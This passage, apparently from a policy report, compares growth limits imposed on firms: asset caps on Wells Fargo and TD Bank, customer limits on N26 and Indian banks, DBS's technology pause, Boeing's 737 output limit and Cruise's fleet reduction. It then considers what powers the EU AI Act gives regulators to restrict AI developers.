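Economists can use such clusters to estimate what regulation costs. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022) built a model in which banks may hold their assets below a threshold to avoid the rules above it. Without the rules, the number of banks would fall smoothly as size increases. A surplus of banks just below the threshold and a shortage just above it indicate how much growth banks are willing to give up to avoid the rules. A bank that would otherwise have $10.5 billion in assets but stops at $9.9 billion loses the profit on $600 million of assets, so it must expect the rules to cost at least as much as that lost profit.

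Siedlarek and Wang found that several banks grew past their thresholds. Wells Fargo was not allowed to exceed its cap, and at first its assets stayed well below that limit. It ended 2018 with $1.895 trillion in assets, $56 billion less than a year earlier, according to *Fed shackles weigh on Wells Fargo*. Its average deposits fell by $42.7 billion that year, while its average loans fell by only $5.5 billion.

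A bank can't fully control how much its customers deposit, so some margin of this kind is sensible. The practical limit may therefore be lower than the legal one. In this case the gap was about 3%, though some of it may have reflected weak business rather than caution.

Evidence of clustering can't show whether a bank limits its reported size by turning customers away or only by shrinking briefly before each reporting date. The Wells Fargo order made brief shrinking less useful by using quarterly averages.

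### Whether conduct improved

Deposits, profits and share prices appear in public records, but mistreatment of customers usually comes to light only when somebody investigates. Because supervisors watch a capped bank more closely, the number of known cases could rise even as its conduct improves. The later cases listed by House Financial Services Committee Democrats therefore show that misconduct continued, but not whether the cap reduced it. Vij left the question open, telling Muccigrosso that it would "be interesting to see if they've actually fixed the issues".

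A better test would compare complaints per account at Wells Fargo with those at JPMorgan and Bank of America, before and after February 2018. That would remove any trend common to all three. It still would not isolate the cap's effect, because Wells Fargo was under a dozen other orders and changed its chief executive in the same period. Publicity about the scandal may also have made its customers quicker to complain.

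Regulators could produce better evidence by sending test customers to branches of several banks every year and recording how often staff pressed them to take products they hadn't asked for. Complaints and publicity would not affect that measure. The visits would have to start before the cap to be useful, and regulators usually have time to arrange them because they warn a bank about its failings long before they restrict its growth.

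## TD Bank, and limits on new customers at other banks

TD Bank has now spent more than two years under an asset cap similar to Wells Fargo's. Regulators in Germany, India and Singapore have restricted other banks by limiting their new customers or activities instead of their assets. A limit on new customers is the closest banking equivalent of a cap on an AI developer's users.

### TD Bank since October 2024

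TD quickly made room under its asset cap. By the end of July 2025, less than ten months after the order, it had cut its U.S. assets by $48 billion to $386 billion, according to American Banker's *TD Bank has shrunk U.S. assets by $48B since asset cap*. It had sold $25 billion of securities and was about halfway through shedding some $35 billion of loans, including car dealer loans and point-of-sale loans to shoppers. It also sold $9 billion of mortgages it had acquired with the broker Scottrade in 2017. The buyer was reportedly Bank of America, according to Banking Dive.

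These sales left TD 11% below its cap, whereas Wells Fargo was about 3% below its own at the end of 2018. At 5% annual growth, TD's assets would take nearly two and a half years to reach the cap. Leo Salom, who runs TD's American business, told analysts that core loans could grow at their historical rate "through the medium term" without breaching it.

TD took much of the cap's cost early, which weakened the incentive the cap gave it to finish remediation quickly. It expected to lose about $1.5 billion on the restructuring, roughly half of what it paid in fines, and it can't recover that money by satisfying the OCC sooner. Some of the loss probably wasn't caused by the cap, since selling a bond below its purchase price only recognises a fall in value that has already happened. Until TD's assets approach the ceiling again, it gives up little growth by delaying. It still has other reasons to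 finish, including the OCC's power to order further cuts and control new branches and products.

Place (2026) reported in *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches* that TD's American profits also grew under the cap, and were growing rapidly by August 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *TD Bank Q4 2026* (2026) reported that average American deposits fell by 5%, but the bank's interest margin rose by a quarter of a percentage point to 3.50%. Credit card balances and loans to mid-sized companies grew. A bank's profit can rise while the bank shrinks. For example, a bank with a margin of 3.25% on $400 billion of assets takes in $13 billion a year. If it shrinks by 5% but raises its margin to 3.5%, it takes in $13.3 billion.

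TD's rising profits show that a bank with plenty of low-margin assets can operate under an asset cap for a couple of years without its profits falling. They don't prove that the cap was harmless, because TD might have earned even more without it. A fair test would compare TD with similar banks that were free to grow, as analysts have done for Wells Fargo.

The cap also covers only part of the group. TD Bank (2024) told investors that it doesn't apply to the investment bank TD Securities or to the group's Canadian and other global businesses. The capped subsidiaries held about 30% of the group's assets, so the parent could still grow elsewhere. Wells Fargo could not, because its order covered the whole group. TD was also not short of money, since it planned to return about C$15 billion to shareholders after selling its stake in the broker Charles Schwab in February 2025, according to TD Bank's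 *Disciplined Execution*.

A cap on one division therefore puts less pressure on the people who run the whole group. That may be fair when the misconduct was confined to that division, and the regulators' findings against TD mostly concerned the division they capped. The cap may also leave a gap, because a large company that TD's American banks turned away might be able to borrow from another part of TD.

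An asset cap is also a poor way to contain money laundering. A criminal who deposits $1 million and transfers it out the next day adds nothing to the bank's assets at the end of the quarter. TD could stay under its cap and still process as many suspicious transactions as before. The OCC's separate controls on new branches, products and markets address this danger more directly.

TD had begun remediation before the OCC imposed the cap, so the cap can't explain why the work started. By the day of the settlement, the bank had recruited 40 new leaders and more than 700 anti-money-laundering specialists. Progress since then has been steadier than at Wells Fargo, which had two sets of plans rejected in its first 14 months. After the financial year that ended in October 2025, TD had completed the "majority" of the work, according to American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation*.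 TD spent $561 million on remediation in the following year and expects to spend between $350 million and $400 million in the next, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026).

TD's chief executive, Raymond Chun, expects managers to complete their part of the work in calendar 2027. The cap could last well beyond that, because the OCC must then verify the corrections and confirm that they last. TD's progress is also self-reported, and Wells Fargo's managers were confident in 2018 too. TD nevertheless plans to open 100 American branches by the end of 2028, subject to regulators' approval, so it evidently expects regulators either to lift the cap or to keep allowing it to expand.

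### N26 and the limit of 50,000 customers a month

N26 is a Berlin bank that serves customers through a mobile app. In May 2021 the German regulator, BaFin, ordered it to improve its controls against money laundering and appointed a special commissioner to report on its progress. BaFin set no limit on the bank's growth at that stage (BaFin 2021). In June, it fined N26 €4.25 million for filing many suspicious transaction reports late.

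In October, the order described in BaFin's *N26 Bank GmbH* (2021) limited N26 to 50,000 new customers a month across all its markets and capped its lending secured by mortgages at €500 million. BaFin blamed the bank's substantial growth for weaknesses in how it managed its technology and outside contractors. It said slower growth would free resources for checking customers' identities and monitoring their transactions.

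This last reason differs from the incentive and control arguments. Even a firm that wants to correct its faults may need the same staff to serve new customers and repair its systems. In that case, a limit on sign-ups speeds up the repairs by freeing staff time, whether or not the firm minds losing the growth.

N26 had been signing up an average of 170,000 customers a month, according to Computer Weekly's *German regulator imposes limit on number of new customers*, so the limit cut the rate by about 70%. The bank could still grow. Banking Dive reported that N26 had 3.7 million "revenue-relevant" customers (those with an open account from which it can earn income) in 2021. An extra 600,000 a year could still have increased that number by up to 16%, compared with 55% at the earlier rate. Under a monthly limit, unlike an asset cap, a firm can't make room for new customers by shedding old ones.

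BaFin later extended the measures, saying N26 had made some progress but still had deficiencies, according to Retail Banker International. Italy's central bank had meanwhile stopped N26 from accepting any new customers in Italy. BaFin raised its own limit to 60,000 in December 2023, as Born2Invest reported, and removed it on June 1, 2024, 31 months after the order became binding. N26 said it had invested more than €100 million over two years in compliance, infrastructure and staff.

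Over those 31 months, the limit allowed about 1.6 million sign-ups, compared with about 5.3 million at the previous rate. Valentin Stalf, one of the founders, said that the restrictions had probably cost N26 "billions" of euros in lost growth, according to AML Intelligence. He had an interest in a high figure, and the number of missed sign-ups overstates how many lasting customers N26 lost. In 2025, without the limit, its revenue-relevant customers increased by 16%, which is well under a million people. Yet N26 was signing up more than 200,000 people a month after the limit ended in 2024, according to Finextra's *Lifting of BaFin restrictions boosts growth at N26*. Evidently, many people who sign up either don't become lasting customers or only replace others who leave.

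### N26's second set of restrictions

BaFin removed N26's limit in 2024, but a special audit that year and a review of the year's accounts both found breaches of supervisory requirements. In December 2025 BaFin announced new restrictions and another special monitor, although the bank had spent hundreds of millions of euros on its controls, according to Bloomberg's *N26 Hit With BaFin Monitor in Fresh Setback for Digital Lender* (2025). BaFin found serious deficiencies in areas including risk management and complaint handling.

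This time BaFin required more capital and restricted new mortgage lending in the Netherlands, but did not limit the number of customers. According to N26's audited report for 2025, *Zusammengefasster Lagebericht und Konzernabschluss*, mortgage loans rose by 61% in a year to €1.96 billion, nearly four times the limit BaFin had set in 2021. N26 stopped accepting new mortgage customers in October 2025.

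The two episodes may concern different faults. The first order focused on money laundering, technology and outsourcing, while the second followed rapid growth in lending. But in both cases BaFin found that N26 lacked a "proper business organisation", a broad term in German banking law. This suggests that N26 may have fixed particular controls without getting much better at building new ones as its business changed. A regulator that tests only the original fault could miss that weakness.

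BaFin's gradual release was sensible in principle, since it allows a regulator to watch how a firm copes with more work before removing the limit. But BaFin raised the limit by only a fifth before abolishing it, and monthly sign-ups then more than tripled. BaFin could not have learned from sign-ups of 60,000 a month whether the controls would work at 200,000. Several larger steps, such as 80,000 and then 120,000, would have been more informative. There is no evidence that the surge caused the faults BaFin later found, but a slower release might have revealed them sooner.

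The second intervention also coincided with new management. Stalf left his post as joint chief executive to join the supervisory board, his co-founder Maximilian Tayenthal left at the end of 2025, and an outsider, Mike Dargan, became chief executive in April 2026. Wells Fargo made lasting progress only after a similar change. N26 made a profit of €1.6 million in 2025 after losing €42 million the year before. By November 2026 it had about six million revenue-relevant customers and wanted to at least double that number by 2030, according to the dpa-AFX report *N26 will Kundenzahl bis 2030 mindestens verdoppeln* (2026).

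### HDFC Bank, Kotak Mahindra and Paytm in India

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), has limited new business at banks with unreliable technology. In December 2020 it stopped HDFC Bank from issuing credit cards to new customers and from launching the products in its "Digital 2.0" programme, after two years of outages in the bank's online and payment services. The latest outage had followed a power failure at the bank's main data centre on November 21, according to a stock exchange filing quoted by The Wire. The RBI also told the bank's board to establish who was responsible.

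HDFC Bank kept serving its existing customers and told investors the measures would not materially affect its overall business, as BloombergQuint's *RBI Bars HDFC Bank From Digital Launches, Sourcing New Credit Card Customers* reported. The RBI let it issue new credit cards again in August 2021, after eight and a half months, and removed the remaining limits, including the one on launching digital products, in March 2022, after 15 months.

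HDFC Bank's restrictions did not prevent a similar failure at Kotak Mahindra, another large Indian bank. The RBI's examinations in 2022 and 2023 found serious deficiencies in Kotak's technology, which the bank failed to correct in a "comprehensive and timely manner", according to the order quoted in Moneylife's *Kotak Mahindra Bank Barred from Onboarding New Customers, Issue Fresh Credit Cards* (2024). Like TD, Kotak left known faults uncorrected even though it had seen a competitor suffer for similar ones.

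In April 2024 the Reserve Bank of India barred Kotak from accepting new customers online or through its app, and from issuing new credit cards. *Supervisory Action against Kotak Mahindra Bank Limited* (2024), the notice announcing the limits, let existing customers, including cardholders, keep using their accounts as before. People could still open an account at a branch. The limits slowed the growth in demand on the systems that had failed and left the bank's other business alone.

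After the RBI imposed the limits, Kotak's shares fell by more than 16% in just over a week, though other news may have contributed (Outlook Business' *Kotak Bank Stock Climbs 2% After RBI Lifts Restrictions*). The bank hired Grant Thornton Bharat as an external auditor to find and help close the gaps in its systems (Outlook Business' *Kotak Mahindra's Curbs Lifted*). The RBI had to approve the audit in advance. It lifted the limits in February 2025, nine and a half months after imposing them, citing the bank's submissions and repairs (Reserve Bank of India's *Removal of Supervisory Restrictions* (2025)).

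Paytm Payments Bank, which held deposits and digital wallets for users of the Paytm payments app, fared much worse. In March 2022 the RBI stopped it from accepting new customers, citing "material supervisory concerns", and told it to appoint a firm to audit its technology. The bank could resume only with the RBI's permission after the audit. Nearly 23 months later, the RBI announced that the audit and a follow-up review had found persistent breaches. It barred the bank from taking further deposits or adding money to customers' wallets. The ban took effect in mid-March 2024, after the RBI briefly extended the deadline. Customers could still withdraw or spend what they had.

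The RBI had set Paytm the strictest possible limit on new customers, with no monthly allowance or exempt branches, and the bank still failed to comply. Michael Hsu's policy would also have moved on to reducing the bank's business at this point. But it is hard to know how long to wait before doing so. Wells Fargo still had not produced an acceptable plan 23 months into its cap, yet it eventually satisfied the Federal Reserve without a break-up. Acting too soon may destroy a business that could have reformed. It also shifts the burden to existing customers, whom the limit on new customers had largely spared.

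### DBS and the six-month pause

DBS, Singapore's largest bank, had repeated outages in 2023. On November 1 the Monetary Authority of Singapore barred it for six months from acquiring new business ventures and making non-essential changes to its technology. DBS could still accept new customers, but it could not reduce its network of branches and cash machines, which customers need when the app fails.

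A freeze on technology changes addresses outages directly, because changes to software and equipment can cause them. It also frees engineers for repairs, and BaFin made the same argument about N26's staff. DBS responded with a programme to make its systems more reliable, and it cut its chief executive's variable pay for 2023 by 30%. Wells Fargo, by contrast, had paid its chief executive a bonus for the year its cap began.

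The pause was the only one of these restrictions with an end date. The Singapore authority reserved the right to extend it, but let it expire on April 30, 2024, after finding that DBS had made substantial progress. It kept a higher capital requirement that it had imposed earlier because of the outages. The continuing capital requirement and the power to extend the pause partly address the concern that a firm will simply wait for a cap to expire.

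### Comparing the durations

| Bank | Trigger | Limit | Duration | Bank's response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD Bank (US, 2024) | Failure to prevent money laundering | Assets of two subsidiaries capped at $434bn | More than two years so far | Shrank by 11%; spent $561m on remediation in fiscal 2026 | Managers aim to finish their work in 2027 |
| N26 (Germany, 2021) | Weak risk management after fast growth | 50,000 new customers a month, later 60,000 | 31 months | Invested over €100m in two years | New restrictions in December 2025 |
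| HDFC Bank (India, 2020) | Repeated outages | No new credit card customers or digital launches | 8½ months for cards, 15 for launches | Expected no material effect; kept serving existing customers | RBI lifted the limits in two stages |
| Kotak Mahindra (India, 2024) | Technology faults left uncorrected | No online sign-ups or new credit cards | 9½ months | Made repairs and commissioned an outside audit | RBI lifted both limits together |
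| Paytm Payments Bank (India, 2022) | "Material supervisory concerns" | No new customers | Nearly 23 months before harsher limits | Failed to correct breaches found by auditors | RBI barred new deposits in 2024 |
| DBS (Singapore, 2023) | Repeated outages | No new ventures or non-essential technology changes | 6 months | Improved its systems and cut executive pay | Pause expired; extra capital requirement remained |

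How long a limit lasts seems to depend on the type of fault. HDFC Bank, Kotak and DBS had unreliable technology, and regulators lifted their limits within 15 months. N26 and TD had to improve their controls against financial crime, which took or is taking much longer, and Wells Fargo needed more than seven years to reform its governance. A plausible reason is that a regulator can count outages before and after repairs, but can't directly measure how much laundered money a bank fails to detect. A fall in suspicious transaction reports could mean either that there is less crime or that the bank is missing more of it.

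These cases can't establish that the type of fault determined how long the restrictions lasted. Asian regulators handled all three outage cases, while German and American regulators handled N26, TD and Wells Fargo. The Asian regulators may have been less demanding or quicker to release banks. Paytm is also an exception, because its release depended on a technology audit, as Kotak's did, but it was never released. Differences in the banks' resources don't explain the pattern. HDFC Bank, Kotak and DBS were large and profitable, but so was Wells Fargo.

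The durations also depend on when one starts counting. Kotak's limits lasted nine and a half months, but the RBI identified the faults in its 2022 examination, so the bank took more than two years to correct them. N26 had been under an order for about five months when BaFin added the limit on customers. The authority set the length of DBS's six-month pause in advance, so it is little evidence of how quickly the bank could have finished.

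An average would be even less reliable. The limits on N26, HDFC Bank, Kotak and DBS lasted about 15 months on average, counting HDFC Bank's until its final release. Adding Wells Fargo doubles the average to 30 months. Neither figure includes TD, whose cap continues, or Paytm, which did not win release. Leaving out unfinished and failed cases makes growth limits look shorter and more successful than they are. The date of the comparison also matters, since N26 would have looked like a success in summer 2024.

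Some restrictions never become public. The European Central Bank reportedly limited new product launches by the digital bank Revolut until Revolut improved its internal controls. finews.ch's *EZB bremst Revolut bei Produkte-Offensive aus* (2026) attributed this to a media report, not to an announcement by the regulator. The public cases overstate how long limits last if undisclosed restrictions usually end quickly, but they could understate it if regulators also keep quiet about undisclosed restrictions that fail.

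Banks that correct their faults after a private warning don't appear in the table either, so it has the same selection problem as studies of enforcement orders. A better study would start with every bank that one regulator had warned about the same kind of fault, match banks with similar records of delay, and compare how many of those with and without a limit had corrected the fault three years later. It would also need to follow the banks for several years after the limits ended, because N26 came under new restrictions 18 months after its old ones ended.

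### Matching the limit to the fault

BaFin and the RBI have imposed limits close to the freeze on new customers that one of Wells Fargo's compliance executives favoured. If a bank cannot check new customers' identities properly, limiting how many it takes on also limits how many it can wrongly admit. An asset cap does not guarantee this, because the bank can add customers while keeping its total assets under the cap.

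A limit on new customers is less effective when the danger comes from existing ones. It would not have stopped money launderers who already had accounts at N26 or TD, and Kotak's existing customers could still make more transactions on its overloaded systems. It also doesn't limit what a firm sells to each customer. N26's mortgage lending required a separate ceiling in 2021, and once that ceiling no longer applied, mortgages became the fastest-growing part of its loan book.

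The same distinction would matter for an AI developer, even if a regulator could count its users reliably. A limit on new users could contain a fault in how the developer screens people for access to a dangerous capability. It would be much less effective if existing users could get a more powerful model the next day.

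## Limits on aircraft output and robotaxi fleets

Two American regulators have limited the growth of companies whose products could injure people if they failed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has restricted Boeing's output of 737 MAX jets since January 2024 and has raised the limit twice. In August 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors (GM), halve its driverless fleet in San Francisco. Cruise lost its permits within ten weeks of the reduction, and GM gave up the robotaxi business within sixteen months.

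### Boeing's limit of 38 jets a month

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing had delivered the jet without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day. On January 24 it set out the inspections they needed before flying again. It also told Boeing that it would not approve higher MAX output or new production lines until the company had resolved its quality-control problems (FAA, 2024).

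The announcement did not specify a production limit. The FAA later explained that Boeing could keep its current monthly rate but not raise it, according to Aviación al Día's *FAA ends MAX 9 partial grounding but bars Boeing from increasing output* (2024). In practice, this limited Boeing to 38 jets a month.

The announcement also cited no legal basis for the limit. The most likely basis is Boeing's production certificate, the licence to build copies of an approved design. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* lets the FAA include in such a certificate any "terms required in the interest of safety". The FAA also had practical leverage, because Boeing needed its approval for a new production line and, since 2019, the agency had issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX, the last step before delivery. In March 2024 the aviation news service Leeham News (2024) reported that the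 FAA was considering suspending Boeing's production certificate altogether, a threat that gave the company little reason to contest a milder limit.

The FAA could therefore act within three weeks of the accident, without negotiating a long consent order. But its announcement left out much of what the bank orders specified, including how to count output and what evidence would satisfy the regulator.

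Fines played a small part. The FAA sought $3.1 million from Boeing for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including the door plug incident (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*). Boeing's revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was $22.7 billion.

### Inspectors and six measures of quality

The FAA sent more inspectors to Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, and to the fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, in Wichita, Kansas. According to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024), a six-week audit found multiple apparent breaches of quality-control requirements at the two companies. Boeing's included problems with how it controlled its manufacturing process and handled and stored parts.

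The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan, and Boeing presented one on May 30. The agency said its senior officials would then meet Boeing weekly and its inspectors would make extra checks at critical points of production (FAA, 2024). Weekly meetings had not been enough at Wells Fargo, but the FAA's inspectors could examine the aircraft as well as the paperwork.

Boeing tracks the health of its production with six measures, which Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality* (2026) defines without giving the values it must reach:

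- the share of employees who are proficient in core skills
- hours spent redoing faulty work from suppliers and Boeing's own parts factories
- shortages of parts per day
- hours of rework per aircraft in final assembly
- unfinished jobs that remain when an aircraft leaves the factory
- faults per aircraft that earlier checks missed, counted shortly before delivery.

Accidents are too rare to be a useful test of whether a faster production line is causing problems. Boeing had permission to build 42 jets a month for about seven months before its next increase, or roughly 300 aircraft at most. If one jet in 1,000 had a defect as serious as the missing bolts, there would be a 74% chance that none of those 300 had it. Rework and unfinished jobs are common enough to reveal problems within weeks.

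However, these measures rely on Boeing's records, and poor records were part of the original failure. Workers had opened the door plug so that others could repair the fuselage beside it, but nobody documented the removal, so a count of recorded rework would have missed it. Boeing has since introduced random audits of documented removals, but those would not by themselves catch an undocumented one. Boeing also reports that unfinished jobs on 737s leaving the factory have fallen by half since March 2024, which is encouraging if its staff now record such jobs more reliably than before.

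The FAA had a better check on Boeing's honesty. From September 2025, it and Boeing issued airworthiness certificates for some jets in alternate weeks. If Boeing's inspectors had been more lenient, the FAA should have found more faults in its own weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that the two sets of inspectors had comparable findings over eight months, and in July 2026 it returned the whole task to Boeing for the 737 MAX and 787. The comparison can't reveal faults that both sets of inspectors miss. They may well miss some, since the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) had judged those processes ineffective.

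### A limit that Boeing seldom reached

The FAA raised its limit after 21 months. For roughly the first 14, Boeing built fewer jets than it was allowed. Hepher and Lampert (2024) reported in *Boeing 737 output drops on quality checks, more FAA audits, sources say* that Boeing's monthly rate fell to single digits in late March 2024. A machinists' strike then idled the factories for almost eight weeks. Boeing (2025) reported that production reached 38 a month in the second quarter of 2025.

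The limit therefore can't explain most of the slowdown. Hepher and Lampert's sources attributed the fall in March 2024 to tougher FAA checks and to workers slowing the line to finish outstanding jobs. RTÉ quoted Boeing's finance chief, Brian West, as saying, "We're deliberately going to slow to get this right." West had an interest in presenting the slowdown as voluntary, but Boeing would have been building 38 jets a month if the limit had been holding it back.

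The limit therefore cost Boeing almost nothing for more than a year, much as Wells Fargo's cap cost the bank almost nothing when loan demand was weak. It did stop Boeing from speeding up after the strike to make up for lost output, and the ban on new production lines applied no matter how few jets the existing lines produced. But the FAA's inspections probably did more than the limit to change how Boeing worked in 2024.

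The limit finally held Boeing back for a few months in 2025. The FAA raised it to 42 that October and, after a final review, supported an increase to the current limit of 47 in May 2026. Boeing had tested its production system at 47 before that review began, according to AviationPros' *FAA approves Boeing's next Max production increase, CEO Ortberg says*. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, expected to reach the new rate within "the next couple of months", according to Boeing's *737 'off and rolling' toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026). It has taken longer because wing production has lagged, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*, so Boeing's own factories again limit its output.

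Boeing plans to build 52 737 MAXs a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. Higher rates depend on a new line in Everett, Washington. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in November, in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, that the FAA had added the 737 to Boeing's production certificate there but still had to finish an audit before Boeing could deliver jets from the line.

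Boeing once hoped to build 57 jets a month at Renton alone, but Ortberg told investors that it could not do so "with our current safety and quality processes". Careful work evidently takes more factory space and time per jet than Boeing had planned for. This supports the argument that a firm with weak controls should not grow until it has fixed them, because some of its apparent capacity may have come from skipping steps.

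Boeing's customers were also less able to leave than Wells Fargo's depositors were. Boeing had more than 6,200 commercial aircraft on order in April 2026, and a new customer for a 737 MAX would have had to wait until the 2030s. When a company has that many orders, a limit on output mostly delays sales, so it costs the company less. Airlines bear part of the cost by flying older jets for longer.

### Cruise's halved fleet

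On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car with a passenger inside collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. The next day, the DMV, which issues permits for the driverless vehicles, asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city. Cruise agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night until the department finished investigating and the company took corrective action.

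This was harsher than the bank caps, which let each bank keep the size it had. It also worked faster, since it took cars off the road at once. The expected number of crashes is

cars in operation × hours driven per car × crashes per hour of driving

and halving the first term halves the total, even if the cars are no safer than before. But the limit applied only to San Francisco. Cruise also ran driverless cars in other cities, including Phoenix and Austin, where it could still expand.

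On October 2, about six weeks after the cut, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cutting the fleet had made such an accident less likely, but every remaining car ran software that could respond the same way.

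Cruise's representatives met the DMV the next day and did not mention the dragging. The department said the video it was shown ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise said it had played the full recording. A review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that staff had intended to rely on the video to show the dragging, although a poor internet connection may have prevented officials from seeing it clearly. The review criticised Cruise's leadership, judgement and "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

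On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Its two main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The second reason made a smaller fleet useless as a remedy, because a regulator that sets a limit of 50 cars has to estimate how dangerous each car is, and the DMV had been relying on Cruise for much of that information.

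Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days after California suspended its permits, and recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023, and the company then cut about a quarter of its staff. It began driving again in other states in 2024 with people at the wheel, but never regained its Californian driverless permits. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM blamed the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. The suspension probably contributed to both problems, since Waymo kept operating in San Francisco while Cruise could not.

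Cruise's federal penalties totaled $2 million, or 0.02% of what GM had spent on the business. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for omitting the dragging from its crash reports, and accepted at least two years of additional reporting. In November it admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. In return, the Justice Department deferred prosecution.

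### Counting jets and counting cars

| | Boeing | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity limited | 737 MAX jets built per month | Driverless cars operating in San Francisco at one time |
| First level | 38, the rate allowed in January 2024 | 50 by day and 150 by night, half the previous fleet |
| Form | FAA refusal to approve expansion | DMV request that Cruise accepted |
| Outside check on safety | Inspectors in the factory and a certificate for every jet | Largely the company's own reports and data |
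| Condition for growth | Quality-control problems resolved | Investigation finished and corrective action taken |
| Outcome | 42 from October 2025, 47 from May 2026 | Permits suspended after 67 days |

Boeing's limit restricts how many jets it can build each month. Dozens of new jets still enter service every month and may carry passengers for decades, so the limit does little to contain a fault that Boeing has already built into them. It can work because inspectors check each aircraft before delivery. With the same number of inspectors, going from 38 jets a month to 47 leaves about a fifth less time to inspect each one, which is one reason to limit the rate. A robotaxi can pass inspection and still make a dangerous decision in a traffic situation that nobody thought to test. Limiting the number of robotaxis in use reduces the harm from faults that inspectors can't find beforehand.

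Aircraft output and robotaxi fleet size are harder to manipulate than a bank's assets. Wells Fargo could make room under its cap by turning away deposits or selling loans, but Boeing can't exceed the FAA's limit of 38 on one kind of jet by building fewer of another. Outsiders still can't always verify output. Reuters' *Boeing denies drop in output after report of 737 setback* reports that Boeing disputed a trade publication's claim that output had reached 38 in February 2025 and then fallen to 31. A company could also count a jet as built while much of the work on it remained unfinished. Deliveries are easier to check than production because each jet needs a certificate before it is delivered.

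Neither count measures how dangerous each unit is. A software update could change the behaviour of every Cruise car overnight while the fleet stayed at 50. The FAA and the bank regulators had staff who could look for such changes in risk themselves. OCC officials could doubt what Wells Fargo's chief executive told Congress without closing the bank, because the agency's examiners had other ways to find out what was happening there. The DMV had far less independent knowledge of Cruise, so when it stopped trusting the company, it had few options other than a full suspension.

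### How fast to let a company grow again

The FAA raised Boeing's limit twice, by 11% and 12%, about seven months apart. It has kept a limit in place after each increase, whereas BaFin raised N26's limit once, by a small amount, and then removed it. Boeing's trial at 47 jets a month also gave the FAA some evidence about the higher rate before the agency approved it.

Partial increases also reward a company for partial progress, so its managers don't have to wait years to benefit. But each increase weakens the incentive to finish the work. Now that Boeing can't build as many jets as the FAA allows, it gains nothing immediate from meeting the conditions for a production rate of 52. Stephanie Pope, the head of its commercial aircraft unit, wanted her team to stabilise at 47 before moving to 52, according to *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and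 Shepardson, 2026). A regulator would want the same, but this approach depends on managers staying patient while customers wait.

The DMV never reached the point of increasing Cruise's fleet. In April 2025 it proposed rules that would give it formal power to restrict a company's fleet size or operating area as a step short of suspension. If it uses such a power, it will have to decide how much safe driving to require before an increase, and a strict limit makes that evidence slower to collect. To be 95% confident that robotaxis cause fewer than one serious injury per million miles, the regulator would need about three million miles of driving without one. If each car drove 100 miles a day, this would take 150 days with 200 cars and 300 days with 100. The regulator could use near misses and sudden braking as earlier signs, much as the FAA uses rework, but it would depend on the company to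 record them. The injury test also depends on honest reporting, because concealing a single injury could turn a failed test into a pass.

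## Powers over AI developers and the restrictions imposed so far

The FAA and the California DMV had leverage over Boeing and Cruise because they issued the certificates and permits those companies needed. No statute in the United States or the European Union requires a licence to train or release a general-purpose AI model, so a regulator that wants to limit a developer must find the power elsewhere. No AI law in force in either place expressly provides for a growth cap, and no one seems to have publicly proposed copying the bank regulators' asset caps. The existing powers, and most of those lawmakers have proposed, concern a single model or a single use.

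### What the European Commission can restrict

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can formally do no more than request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a provider that ignores the request risks a fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calculates that the maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The maximum fine is 4% under European data protection law and 6% under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.

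The Commission's power to restrict supply may let it close a model to new customers while existing customers keep using it. That would cap the growth of one model in one market. The developer could still launch other models, add computers and grow outside Europe, much as TD Bank's parent can grow outside the United States.

Article 93 also describes a procedure that resembles a consent order. Before requesting a measure, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of one of the most advanced models offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. For example, a developer could offer to cap a risky feature at its current number of users until a new safeguard works. But the commitments must address a systemic risk, so this procedure is better suited to dangerous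 models than to developers with a record of false reports.

The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) lists the duties for the most advanced models: testing them against attack, reducing systemic risks, protecting them from theft and reporting serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office regards technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers if those discussions are not enough.

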